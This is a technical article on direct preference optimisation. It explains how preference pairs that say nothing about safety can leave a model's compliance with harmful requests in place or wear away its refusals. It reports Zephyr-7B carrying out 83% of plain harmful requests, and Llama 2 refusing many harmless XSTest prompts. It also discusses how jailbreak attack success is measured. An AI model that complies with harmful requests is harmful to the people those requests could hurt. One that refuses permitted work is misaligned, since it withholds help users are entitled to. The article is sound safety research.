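# How direct preference optimisation fails on safety when its comparison data does not cover safety

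## How DPO learns from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses. A person or another model has marked one response as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected), and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers use DPO near the end of a model's training to shape how it answers, including whether it declines requests that could get somebody hurt. Whether it declines such requests depends heavily on which pairs the developers collected. If the pairs cover only recipes and spreadsheet formulas, none of them compares helping someone build a bomb with declining to help, and training on them can leave the model's harmful behaviour in place or make it worse.

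Seeing why takes a little algebra, and before that some history.

### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pretrained model can continue a document, but it has not been taught to respond to a question with an answer. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it to imitate example answers. Preference training usually comes after SFT. One advantage is that judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO.

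OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later training on human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to GPT-3, using about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers. Hired labellers then ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned from those rankings to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. Finally, the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, to train the model on its own answers to 31,000 prompts, as scored by the reward model. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

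PPO is laborious, though. Developers first have to train the reward model. The main model then has to write fresh answers throughout training, which is slow. PPO also needs another network to estimate how much reward to expect. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls this network the critic. With a frozen copy of the starting model, developers have four networks to manage. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on this kind of training, many groups were struggling to reproduce the pipeline in the open when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, and most models that people called "aligned" had gone through only SFT.

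DPO keeps the preference pairs and the goal of the PPO pipeline but drops the reward model, the critic and the generation of answers during training. The remaining procedure resembles ordinary supervised learning, in which training computes the model's probabilities for two given responses, compares them and adjusts the model. The method spread fast once people had found workable settings, mostly surprisingly low learning rates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Zephyr-β in October 2023, then Tülu 2 and 3, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO.

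DPO is more convenient than PPO but apparently performs slightly worse on general benchmarks. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained 13-billion-parameter models both ways on the same five datasets and found PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average. Many developers now use DPO alongside reinforcement learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their open reasoning model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks including some that a program can check, and saw gains at every stage.

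### Deriving the loss

PPO and DPO start from the same objective. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $r(x,y)$ for the reward (how good the response is), and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the response. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, normally the SFT model. The aim is to find the model that solves

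$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model has never scored reliably, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty, so a lower β lets the model move further from the reference model.

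For this objective one can write down the best possible model exactly. Take a single prompt. Maximising the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same as minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now fold the reward into the logarithm by defining

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The model has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$ itself.

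The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. With β at 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

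$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward for a response is now expressed in terms of how much more probable the best model makes it than the reference model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

What remains is to connect rewards with human choices. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the probability of someone preferring $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser) depends only on the difference between their rewards:

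$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give one half, and a large lead gives a probability near one. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. The sum that nobody could compute is gone. Now replace the unknown best model with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and write $\Delta(y)$ for the change in a response's log probability since preference training began: its log probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward difference becomes the margin:

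$$m=\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big].$$

The margin $m$ measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Minimising it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. A separate reward model is trained the same way, but in DPO the language model also serves as the reward model.

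In theory, the cancellation does not limit what DPO can learn. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each reward function can be represented by a language model, up to such a shift.

### What one update does

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

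$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The bracket with the two gradients moves the parameters in the direction that makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights this step. It is close to one when the model has the pair badly in the wrong order and close to zero once the chosen response is well ahead, so the pairs that the model still gets wrong have the most influence on training. β scales the whole step and also appears in the margin.

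The weight is important because training can fail without it. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation, the model trained this way printed the word "when" over and over.

Some numbers help. At the start the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin of every pair is 0, the modelled preference is 0.5 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Set β to 0.1, the paper's default, and suppose that one update (an unrealistically large one) raises the log probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5. The chosen response is now about 7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 150 times less probable. Then

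$$m = 0.1\times\big(2-(-5)\big)=0.7,\qquad \sigma(0.7)=0.668,\qquad -\log 0.668=0.403.$$

The modelled preference has risen from 0.5 to 0.668 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.403. The weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.332, so the pair will have less effect on the next update.

With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same change in probabilities would give a margin of 3.5, a preference of 0.971 and a weight of only 0.029, so the pair would have little further effect on training. With β at 0.1, the pair keeps changing the model, which is how a low β lets the model move further from the reference model.

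The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log probability, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement. If the log probability of the chosen response had fallen by 3 and that of the rejected response by 10, the margin would again be 0.7 and the loss again 0.403.

### Where pairs come from, and which ones concern safety

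In the original recipe, the reference model writes both responses and people then label them. Pairs are on-policy when the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy when other models or people did. Off-policy pairs are common because they are easy to reuse. In a typical case, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) trained a range of other models on 378,301 pairs that the Allen Institute for AI had built from the answers of its own small OLMo 2 model.

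Nobody has to judge each pair individually. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, for 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The larger model's answer is chosen because that model is usually better. This rule is sensible for mathematics or prose, but when both models should decline a request, it does not guarantee that the chosen answer is the safer one.

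Five kinds of pair matter for safety, and they differ in what they set against what.

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | What the comparison teaches directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over harmful compliance | Harmful | Declines | Carries out the request | Decline this request |
| Two refusals | Harmful | Declines, in a better way | Declines, in a worse way | How to word a refusal |
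| Two harmful answers | Harmful | Complies; less harmful or more useful | Complies; more harmful or less useful | Which harmful answer to give |
| Helpful answer over needless refusal | Harmless, may look risky | Answers | Declines | Do not decline this request |
| Ordinary helpfulness | Harmless | More useful answer | Less useful answer | What a good answer looks like |

A comparison pair directly trains the model to decline a harmful request only when the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful compliance. A pair of refusals does not do this, because neither response complies, though a dataset may well count the pair as safety data. The update raises the probability of the chosen response whatever it contains, so if both responses are bomb recipes and the vaguer one is chosen, the update pushes the model directly towards the vaguer recipe.

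Such pairs occur in real data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons. Each pair has one label for the more helpful response and another for the safer one, and each response is also labelled safe or unsafe. Because DPO accepts only one winner per pair, they chose the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer response otherwise. When both were unsafe, an unsafe response won, and the standard DPO loss can't take that into account, though some later losses do use the safety labels.

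A dataset's name or description doesn't reliably show which kinds of pairs it holds, so one has to read the pairs. No source in the OLMo 2 mix is labelled "safety", yet some of the mix's pairs reuse safety prompts from the SFT stage.

Developers can also generate the kinds of answers they want to compare. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recipe in which the model samples three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one. For every prompt, the model also generates one answer under a system instruction to refuse, so the candidates always include a refusal. That refusal can serve as the chosen response if the prompt is harmful and as the rejected response if it is harmless.

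### Measuring whether the result is safe

The DPO paper's experiments covered the sentiment of film reviews, summaries of forum posts, and dialogue. For dialogue, GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful. None of the experiments measured compliance with harmful requests. Later work on safety relies mainly on three measures.

The simplest measure of safety is the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. Xu and colleagues report a similar measure, the safety rate, which is the share of responses that a separate evaluation model judges safe. The two can differ because a rambling answer that contains no harmful information is safe but isn't a refusal.

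Attack success rate looks at the same behaviour from the attacker's side, often with prompts that disguise the request or add text that an algorithm has tuned to defeat refusals (jailbreaks). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour $b$ and $N$ test prompts as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),\,b\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's response and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The formula is simple and the trouble is all in $c$. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacking models, 66 of which used this measure, and ran eight of the literature's evaluators on identical outputs from two Llama models. For one attack the success rates came out anywhere from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2%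 for one model and 5.0% for the other. One commercial classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. With a judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, moving the cutoff from 3 to 5 cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

Details of the test can matter as much as the judge. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% under older metrics that searched for set phrases. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a percentage counts individual answers or requests with at least one success among several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 40% of requests. Small gaps between attack success rates from different papers mean very little. A comparison is more informative when the same evaluator, with the same settings, has scored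 the model before and after training.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model declines a harmless request. Tests for it use harmless prompts that look risky. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, such as a request about killing a person. Results from two 2023 models show why a test needs both kinds of prompt. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7B model fully refused under 1% of them, but it also complied with the most unsafe prompts in the set.

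Studies differ in how they identify refusals. Röttger and colleagues read every response by hand. The automated measure in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of a response with a list of stock refusals and counts any close enough match, so an answer that begins with an apology and then helps still counts as a refusal. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes a response that its benchmark counted as a refusal even though it offered safe alternatives and seemed informative and helpful.

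A single score after training is not enough to measure the effect of DPO, because the model already has behaviours learned in SFT. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) therefore takes the refusal rate on harmful prompts after SFT, subtracts the rate after DPO, and treats the difference as refusal lost in preference training.

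## What the training objective leaves open when no pair concerns harm

The DPO loss is an average over the preference pairs in the dataset, with no other terms. Suppose the dataset's only pair compares two answers to a request for a soup recipe. Two models finish training with a margin of 0.7 on that pair, so both have a loss of 0.403. When asked for instructions to build a bomb, one model declines 99 times in 100 and the other supplies them 99 times in 100. This difference doesn't affect the loss, because the dataset contains no answers to the bomb request.

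Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the loss in a form that makes this easy to see. Give every combination of prompt and response its own place in one enormous list, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in log probability since preference training began. For pair number $i$, let $q_i$ be a list of the same length with $+1$ in the place of the chosen response, $-1$ in the place of the rejected response and 0 everywhere else. Then, up to division by the number of pairs,

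$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,q_i^{\top}\Delta\big).$$

Almost every entry in every $q_i$ is zero, since real datasets contain only a tiny share of possible prompts and responses. For a prompt with no pairs, all the entries are zero, so the loss is the same whatever probabilities the model assigns to the responses.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that even with unlimited data, if the source of the data never produces a certain response to a prompt, the trained model's probability for that response doesn't affect the loss and can be arbitrary. A million more comparisons about soup would constrain only the model's answers about soup.

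The objective behind DPO includes a KL penalty for departing from the reference model, but the DPO loss compares the trained model with the reference only on the responses in the pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the penalty therefore restrains the model only on the data. PPO computes its penalty on answers the model has just written, so developers can apply it to any prompt they supply, with or without comparisons.

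PPO doesn't solve the problem of missing prompts, though. Its penalty applies to harmful requests only if someone includes them among the PPO prompts, and even then a reward model trained without any comparisons about harm scores the answers.

The trained model will still respond to the bomb request, and its response will depend on pretraining, SFT and the side effects of training on other prompts.

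### Side effects of training on other prompts

Side effects occur because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. Take one small training step, with learning rate $\eta$, on a pair for prompt $x$. To a first approximation, the log probability of an answer $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

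The dot product is positive when weight changes that favour the chosen soup recipe also favour $y'$. If the model were a lookup table with separate entries for each prompt, the dot product would be zero, and the answer to the bomb request would stay as it was after SFT. In a neural network it is rarely zero, and its sign does not depend on whether anyone would approve of $y'$.

DPO also relies on this spillover to teach a model anything general, so developers wouldn't want to eliminate it. Song and colleagues simulated a case where it works well. They described each of 100 responses by 16 numbers, made the reward depend on those numbers, and trained on 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. DPO raised the probability of the best of the 100, which appeared in none of the comparisons. They then repeated the simulation with 500 responses whose descriptions had nothing in common, half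 of them covered by comparisons. The average probability of the uncovered half rose again, but nothing in the data indicated which of those responses were good.

Whether spillover makes a model safer depends on what the comparisons have in common with harmful requests. In helpfulness-only data, the better answer is typically more complete or better written. If no pair ranks a refusal above harmful compliance, it is hard to see how the model would learn that preference.

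A model trained on comparisons that don't concern harm may learn a crude rule, such as preferring longer answers. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of summaries, then measured how well the length of an answer predicted its change in log probability on held-out prompts. Length was a stronger predictor in the smaller models and in models that stayed close to the reference model. The researchers hypothesise that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from the simplest features of the data. A preference for longer answers would be a poor guide for a request that deserves a one-sentence refusal, although this experiment didn't test such requests.

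### An unseen answer to a familiar prompt

The data can also omit possible answers to a prompt that does have pairs. Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with one prompt and three possible answers. In the only pair, the first answer is preferred to the second, and the third never appears.

| Model | First answer (chosen) | Second answer (rejected) | Third answer (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
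| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of DPO's solutions | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Write $a$ for the trained model's probability of the first answer and $b$ for that of the second. The reference model rates the two equally, so the DPO loss simplifies to

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. The last two rows of the table therefore have the same loss, even though one of them gives 90% of the probability to an answer nobody has judged.

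The same thing can happen when no probability is exactly zero. A model that gives the first two answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.099 and 0.001, because only the ratio counts, and the second model again leaves 90% for the third answer. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls the underlying problem underspecified. In its analysis, a line of solutions reaches the same loss, and depending on the point on that line, both responses may be more probable than they were under the reference model or both may be less probable.

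PPO cannot produce the bottom row, because its best model only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero. Xu and colleagues prove that the solutions PPO can find, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs, are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. The derivation of DPO shows that every such PPO solution minimises the DPO loss, and the counterexample shows that some minimisers of the DPO loss are not PPO solutions.

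One might suspect that the counterexample works only because DPO has learned the rewards badly. Song and colleagues rule this out. They assume that the rewards implied by the DPO model are accurate on average over the reference model's answers, and show that DPO can still fail without limit if the reference model never gives some possible answer. The guarantee they can prove requires what they call global coverage, meaning that some finite number $C$ satisfies

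$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every model $\pi$ under consideration. If the average squared error in the implied rewards is $\varepsilon$, DPO then falls short of the best model by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The trouble is the size of $C$. An answer to which the reference model gives one chance in a million can push $C$ up to a million. The condition also covers only prompts that can occur in the training distribution, so if harmful requests never occur there, the guarantee doesn't apply to them at all.

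Changing the loss function would not remove the dependence on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, how fast any method can learn from a fixed set of comparisons is limited by their coverage. Coverage is also not sufficient by itself. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO can reach the desired result or its opposite, depending on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

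To test whether these possibilities occur in training, Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. Each prompt had one best response, and the pairs covered only some of the possible comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model fitted to the same pairs also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's penalty kept those responses improbable, and PPO learned the best responses.

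### Does a low starting probability protect the model?

The response in that test began at about the average probability, since an even split among eight responses would give each 0.125. A real language model, by contrast, starts out giving most conceivable answers a probability close to zero, and one might reasonably object that a terrible answer that starts out so unlikely will remain so.

This objection is partly right, because training may not find a bad solution even if that solution minimises the loss. In a model with a separate adjustable score for every answer, a DPO update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount. Suppose the chosen answer starts at 1%, the rejected one at 89% and an unseen one at 10%, and training multiplies the chosen answer's weight by 10 and divides the rejected answer's weight by 10. After rescaling so that the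 probabilities add up to one, the unseen answer has risen to about 35%. No update touched its score, but it gained because the rejected answer lost so much. If the unseen answer had started at 0.01%, with the rejected answer at nearly 99%, it would have ended at only about 0.05%.

Shared weights make this protection less dependable. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested a small recurrent network that picks one of three actions at each step, much as a language model picks tokens. They first trained it to imitate the preferred sequence, which should have made other sequences improbable, and then ran DPO on a single pair. Both sequences in the pair became less probable, and substantial probability still moved to sequences outside it. Because the experiment used one pair and a network far simpler than a chat model, it shows only that SFT doesn't always prevent this shift.

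The objection has a bigger weakness when applied to safety, because it concerns rare answers and harmful compliance often isn't rare. A model that has learned from SFT to answer whatever people ask may comply with most harmful requests before DPO begins, so the finished model can be dangerous even if DPO never raises its probability of complying. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on real safety comparisons, the choice of starting model also made a large difference.

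### Zephyr-7B

The best-known model of this kind is Zephyr-7B-β, which a team at the AI company Hugging Face released in October 2023. The team wanted to turn the pretrained model Mistral 7B into a good chat assistant without any human labelling (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023).

For SFT they used UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They first trained on all of it, but the resulting model had odd habits, such as opening with "I don't have personal experiences" when asked how to clean a car. They then corrected the capitalisation in the data and filtered it to focus on helpfulness and remove undesired responses, which left about 200,000 examples.

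The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models. GPT-4 had rated the answers on criteria such as instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They ran SFT for one pass through the data and DPO for three, with β set to 0.1.

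Zephyr's results were excellent for their time. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, it scored 7.34, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred Zephyr's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 90.6% of the time, and preferred Llama 2 Chat's 92.7% of the time. DPO contributed to Zephyr's scores. In a separate comparison, SFT alone reached 6.64 on MT-Bench, and adding one pass of DPO raised the score to 7.00.

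Neither benchmark measures whether a model declines harmful requests. Tunstall and colleagues state in their paper that "the work does not consider safety considerations of the models", including whether they give illegal advice, and call this an important subject for future work. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, removing the datasets' built-in alignment raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also left it "likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so".

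It was. Mazeika and colleagues put HarmBench's 200 standard harmful requests to a range of models in plain words, with no jailbreak.

| Model | Training against harmful requests | Plain harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | No specific measures | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Several rounds against prompts from human testers | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B with HarmBench's own defence | Continuous training against automated attacks | 1.0% |

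Zephyr and Llama 2 differ in almost everything, from pretraining data to budget, so the 83-point gap between them can't be attributed to preference data alone. The bottom row is a fairer comparison because Mazeika and colleagues started from the same pretrained Mistral model as Zephyr. They used UltraChat for ordinary conversation and added training to refuse. Evidently nothing in the pretrained model prevented refusal, but the defended model was a weaker assistant, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench.

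These results don't isolate the effect of DPO. HarmBench has no result for Zephyr after SFT and before DPO, so the 83% could come entirely from the filtered SFT data. The few sample answers that Tunstall and colleagues published suggest that much of it did. When they asked for a scam text message, the SFT model wrote one about a $50,000 sweepstake, and the DPO model wrote one about a free iPhone, adding a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. The DPO model did a little better on a request for insults, replying more politely than the SFT model. The team wrote that including red-teaming examples (prompts designed to provoke harmful answers) in the DPO step would probably have made the model safer. Two cherry-picked prompts are weak evidence, but they fit the account above, in which DPO on helpfulness pairs leaves existing compliance largely in place.

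The training log that Hugging Face published also shows how little the pairs constrained the model. By the end of training, the log probability of the chosen responses in held-out pairs had fallen by about 45 from its value after SFT, and that of the rejected responses by about 83. The reward margin was healthy, at 3.8. But since both kinds of response had become far less probable, other responses outside these pairs must have become more probable, and the log doesn't record which ones.

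Zephyr is an old model now, but small models that comply by default still exist, and training on pairs that concern harm does not always change this. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop successive versions of a one-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model from carrying out harmful requests. In one attempt, training accuracy was close to 100%, but the model's freely written answers did not change. Since safety pairs did not change that model's behaviour, there is little reason to expect that comparisons of helpfulness alone would have done so. However, a model that already refuses harmful requests can lose some of those refusals when it is trained on comparisons of helpfulness.

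## What helpfulness comparisons do to a model that already refuses

If no pair in the helpfulness data compares a refusal with a compliant answer, the data contain no information about when to refuse, and the model's existing refusals may survive roughly intact. If such pairs exist and raters mostly chose the compliant answer, DPO trains the model directly against refusing.

A simplified case puts numbers on this. Take a group of pairs in which one response refuses, the other complies, and nothing else distinguishes them. Let $p$ be the share of these pairs that the refusal wins. The DPO loss on the group is lowest when the modelled preference for refusing equals $p$, which means that the margin in favour of refusing is

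$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If refusals win half of the comparisons, the margin is zero and the odds of refusing stay the same as the reference model's. If they win 35.5%, the margin is about −0.6. With β at 0.1, fitting those pairs completely would cut the model's odds of refusing, relative to complying, by a factor of about 390.

Training on helpfulness comparisons probably weakens refusals even for prompts outside the data. Refusals of different requests use similar wording, so a weight change that makes one refusal less likely will tend to make others less likely too. This can happen even when the raters chose correctly. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process and gets a lecture on violence should vote against the lecture. But unless other pairs reward refusing harmful requests, training on that vote may weaken those refusals as well.

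### One starting model, fourteen datasets

Besides comparing DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on this question. They took Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that had gone through SFT and already refused many harmful requests, and trained it by DPO on 14 preference datasets separately. (The count includes two versions of UltraFeedback, which differ in how they turn GPT-4's ratings into a winner.)

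| Preference data | Pairs | Safety score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | 60,908 | 92.1 | 51.1 |
| UltraFeedback, average of separate ratings | 60,908 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

Models trained on the other nine datasets scored between 89.5 and 93.1 on safety, so most of the datasets had little effect on it. The two Chatbot Arena datasets were the exceptions, though they were far from the largest. The starting model and the loss were the same throughout, so the data must account for the difference. The Arena models also improved by more than six points on instruction following, so a developer who tracked only that score would have concluded that the training had worked.

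UltraFeedback's pairs seem to contain little information about refusing. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) notes that the dataset falls short on safety. The stable safety score for UltraFeedback may hide some variation, though. When Ivison and colleagues trained only on the pairs whose prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, the score fell to 87.5.

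HH-RLHF is different because its comparisons don't only cover helpfulness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that, with length held constant, responses in HH-RLHF that engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it had a win rate 14 points lower. Training on these pairs therefore favours refusals, and the model's safety score rose slightly.

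Ivison and colleagues also trained with PPO on five of the datasets. On the 2023 Arena data, PPO scored 79.4, which is 12.1 points above DPO but still 12.4 below the starting model. The reward model had learned from the same votes, so switching to PPO reduced the drop but did not remove its cause.

PPO's average lead of 2.3 points on safety across the five datasets came entirely from Arena. On the other four, the two methods finished within 0.7 points of each other, and DPO was ahead by 0.2 on average. Some of PPO's 12-point lead on Arena may be due to the training settings. The DPO runs made three passes through the data with β at 0.01, while PPO made one pass with its penalty at 0.05, so PPO had a stronger pull towards the SFT model.

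### What the averaged score hides

The safety score is the average of two quite different tests. ToxiGen uses prompts written to elicit hateful text about particular groups, and a classifier measures how much of the output is toxic. The other test, XSTest, is scored here by F1, which combines the share of the model's refusals that were warranted with the share of unsafe prompts it refused.

Ivison and colleagues give only the average of the XSTest and ToxiGen scores for the Arena models. Elsewhere in the paper, the SFT model scores 85.3 on XSTest, which implies that about 98% of its ToxiGen outputs were non-toxic. If the 2024 Arena model had stayed at 98% on ToxiGen, its XSTest score would have fallen to about 18. If its XSTest score had stayed at 85.3, about 69% of its ToxiGen outputs would have been toxic. The actual scores are presumably somewhere in between. Both extremes are bad, but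 only an XSTest score near 18 would mean that the model had largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

Models that behave very differently can also have the same F1 score. A model that refused 150 of the 200 unsafe prompts and none of the safe ones would score 85.7, as would a model that refused all 200 along with 67 safe ones. The first model's compliance with a quarter of the harmful requests is a more serious failure than the second's over-refusal. A steady safety score after training on UltraFeedback is therefore good evidence that refusal behaviour didn't change dramatically, but it can't show that the model refuses the same requests as before.

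### Why refusals lose votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user enters a prompt, gets answers from two models and votes for one. By January 2024 it had collected around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A user who asks for something harmful is therefore judging whether they got it, rather than whether the answer was safe.

Ivison and colleagues suggested that Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers, and later analyses of the votes largely support this. *EvalTree* (2025) looked at comparisons in which an automated filter flagged one response as toxic and not the other, often because the other was a refusal. Voters preferred the toxic response in 50.89% of these comparisons and the non-toxic one in about 28%, and the rest were ties. Ivison and colleagues dropped ties before training, and without them the non-toxic response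 wins about 35.5% of the time, the figure in the example above.

Refusals do even worse when counted directly. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, classified the responses in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons. Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, while responses that refused on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when compared with a normal answer. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, so users apparently dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones.

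Some of these votes are reasonable, because models do refuse harmless requests. Pasch found that refusals did better when the prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content. But DPO receives only the pair and the winner, and its loss does not distinguish a vote against refusing a harmless request from a vote for a harmful answer.

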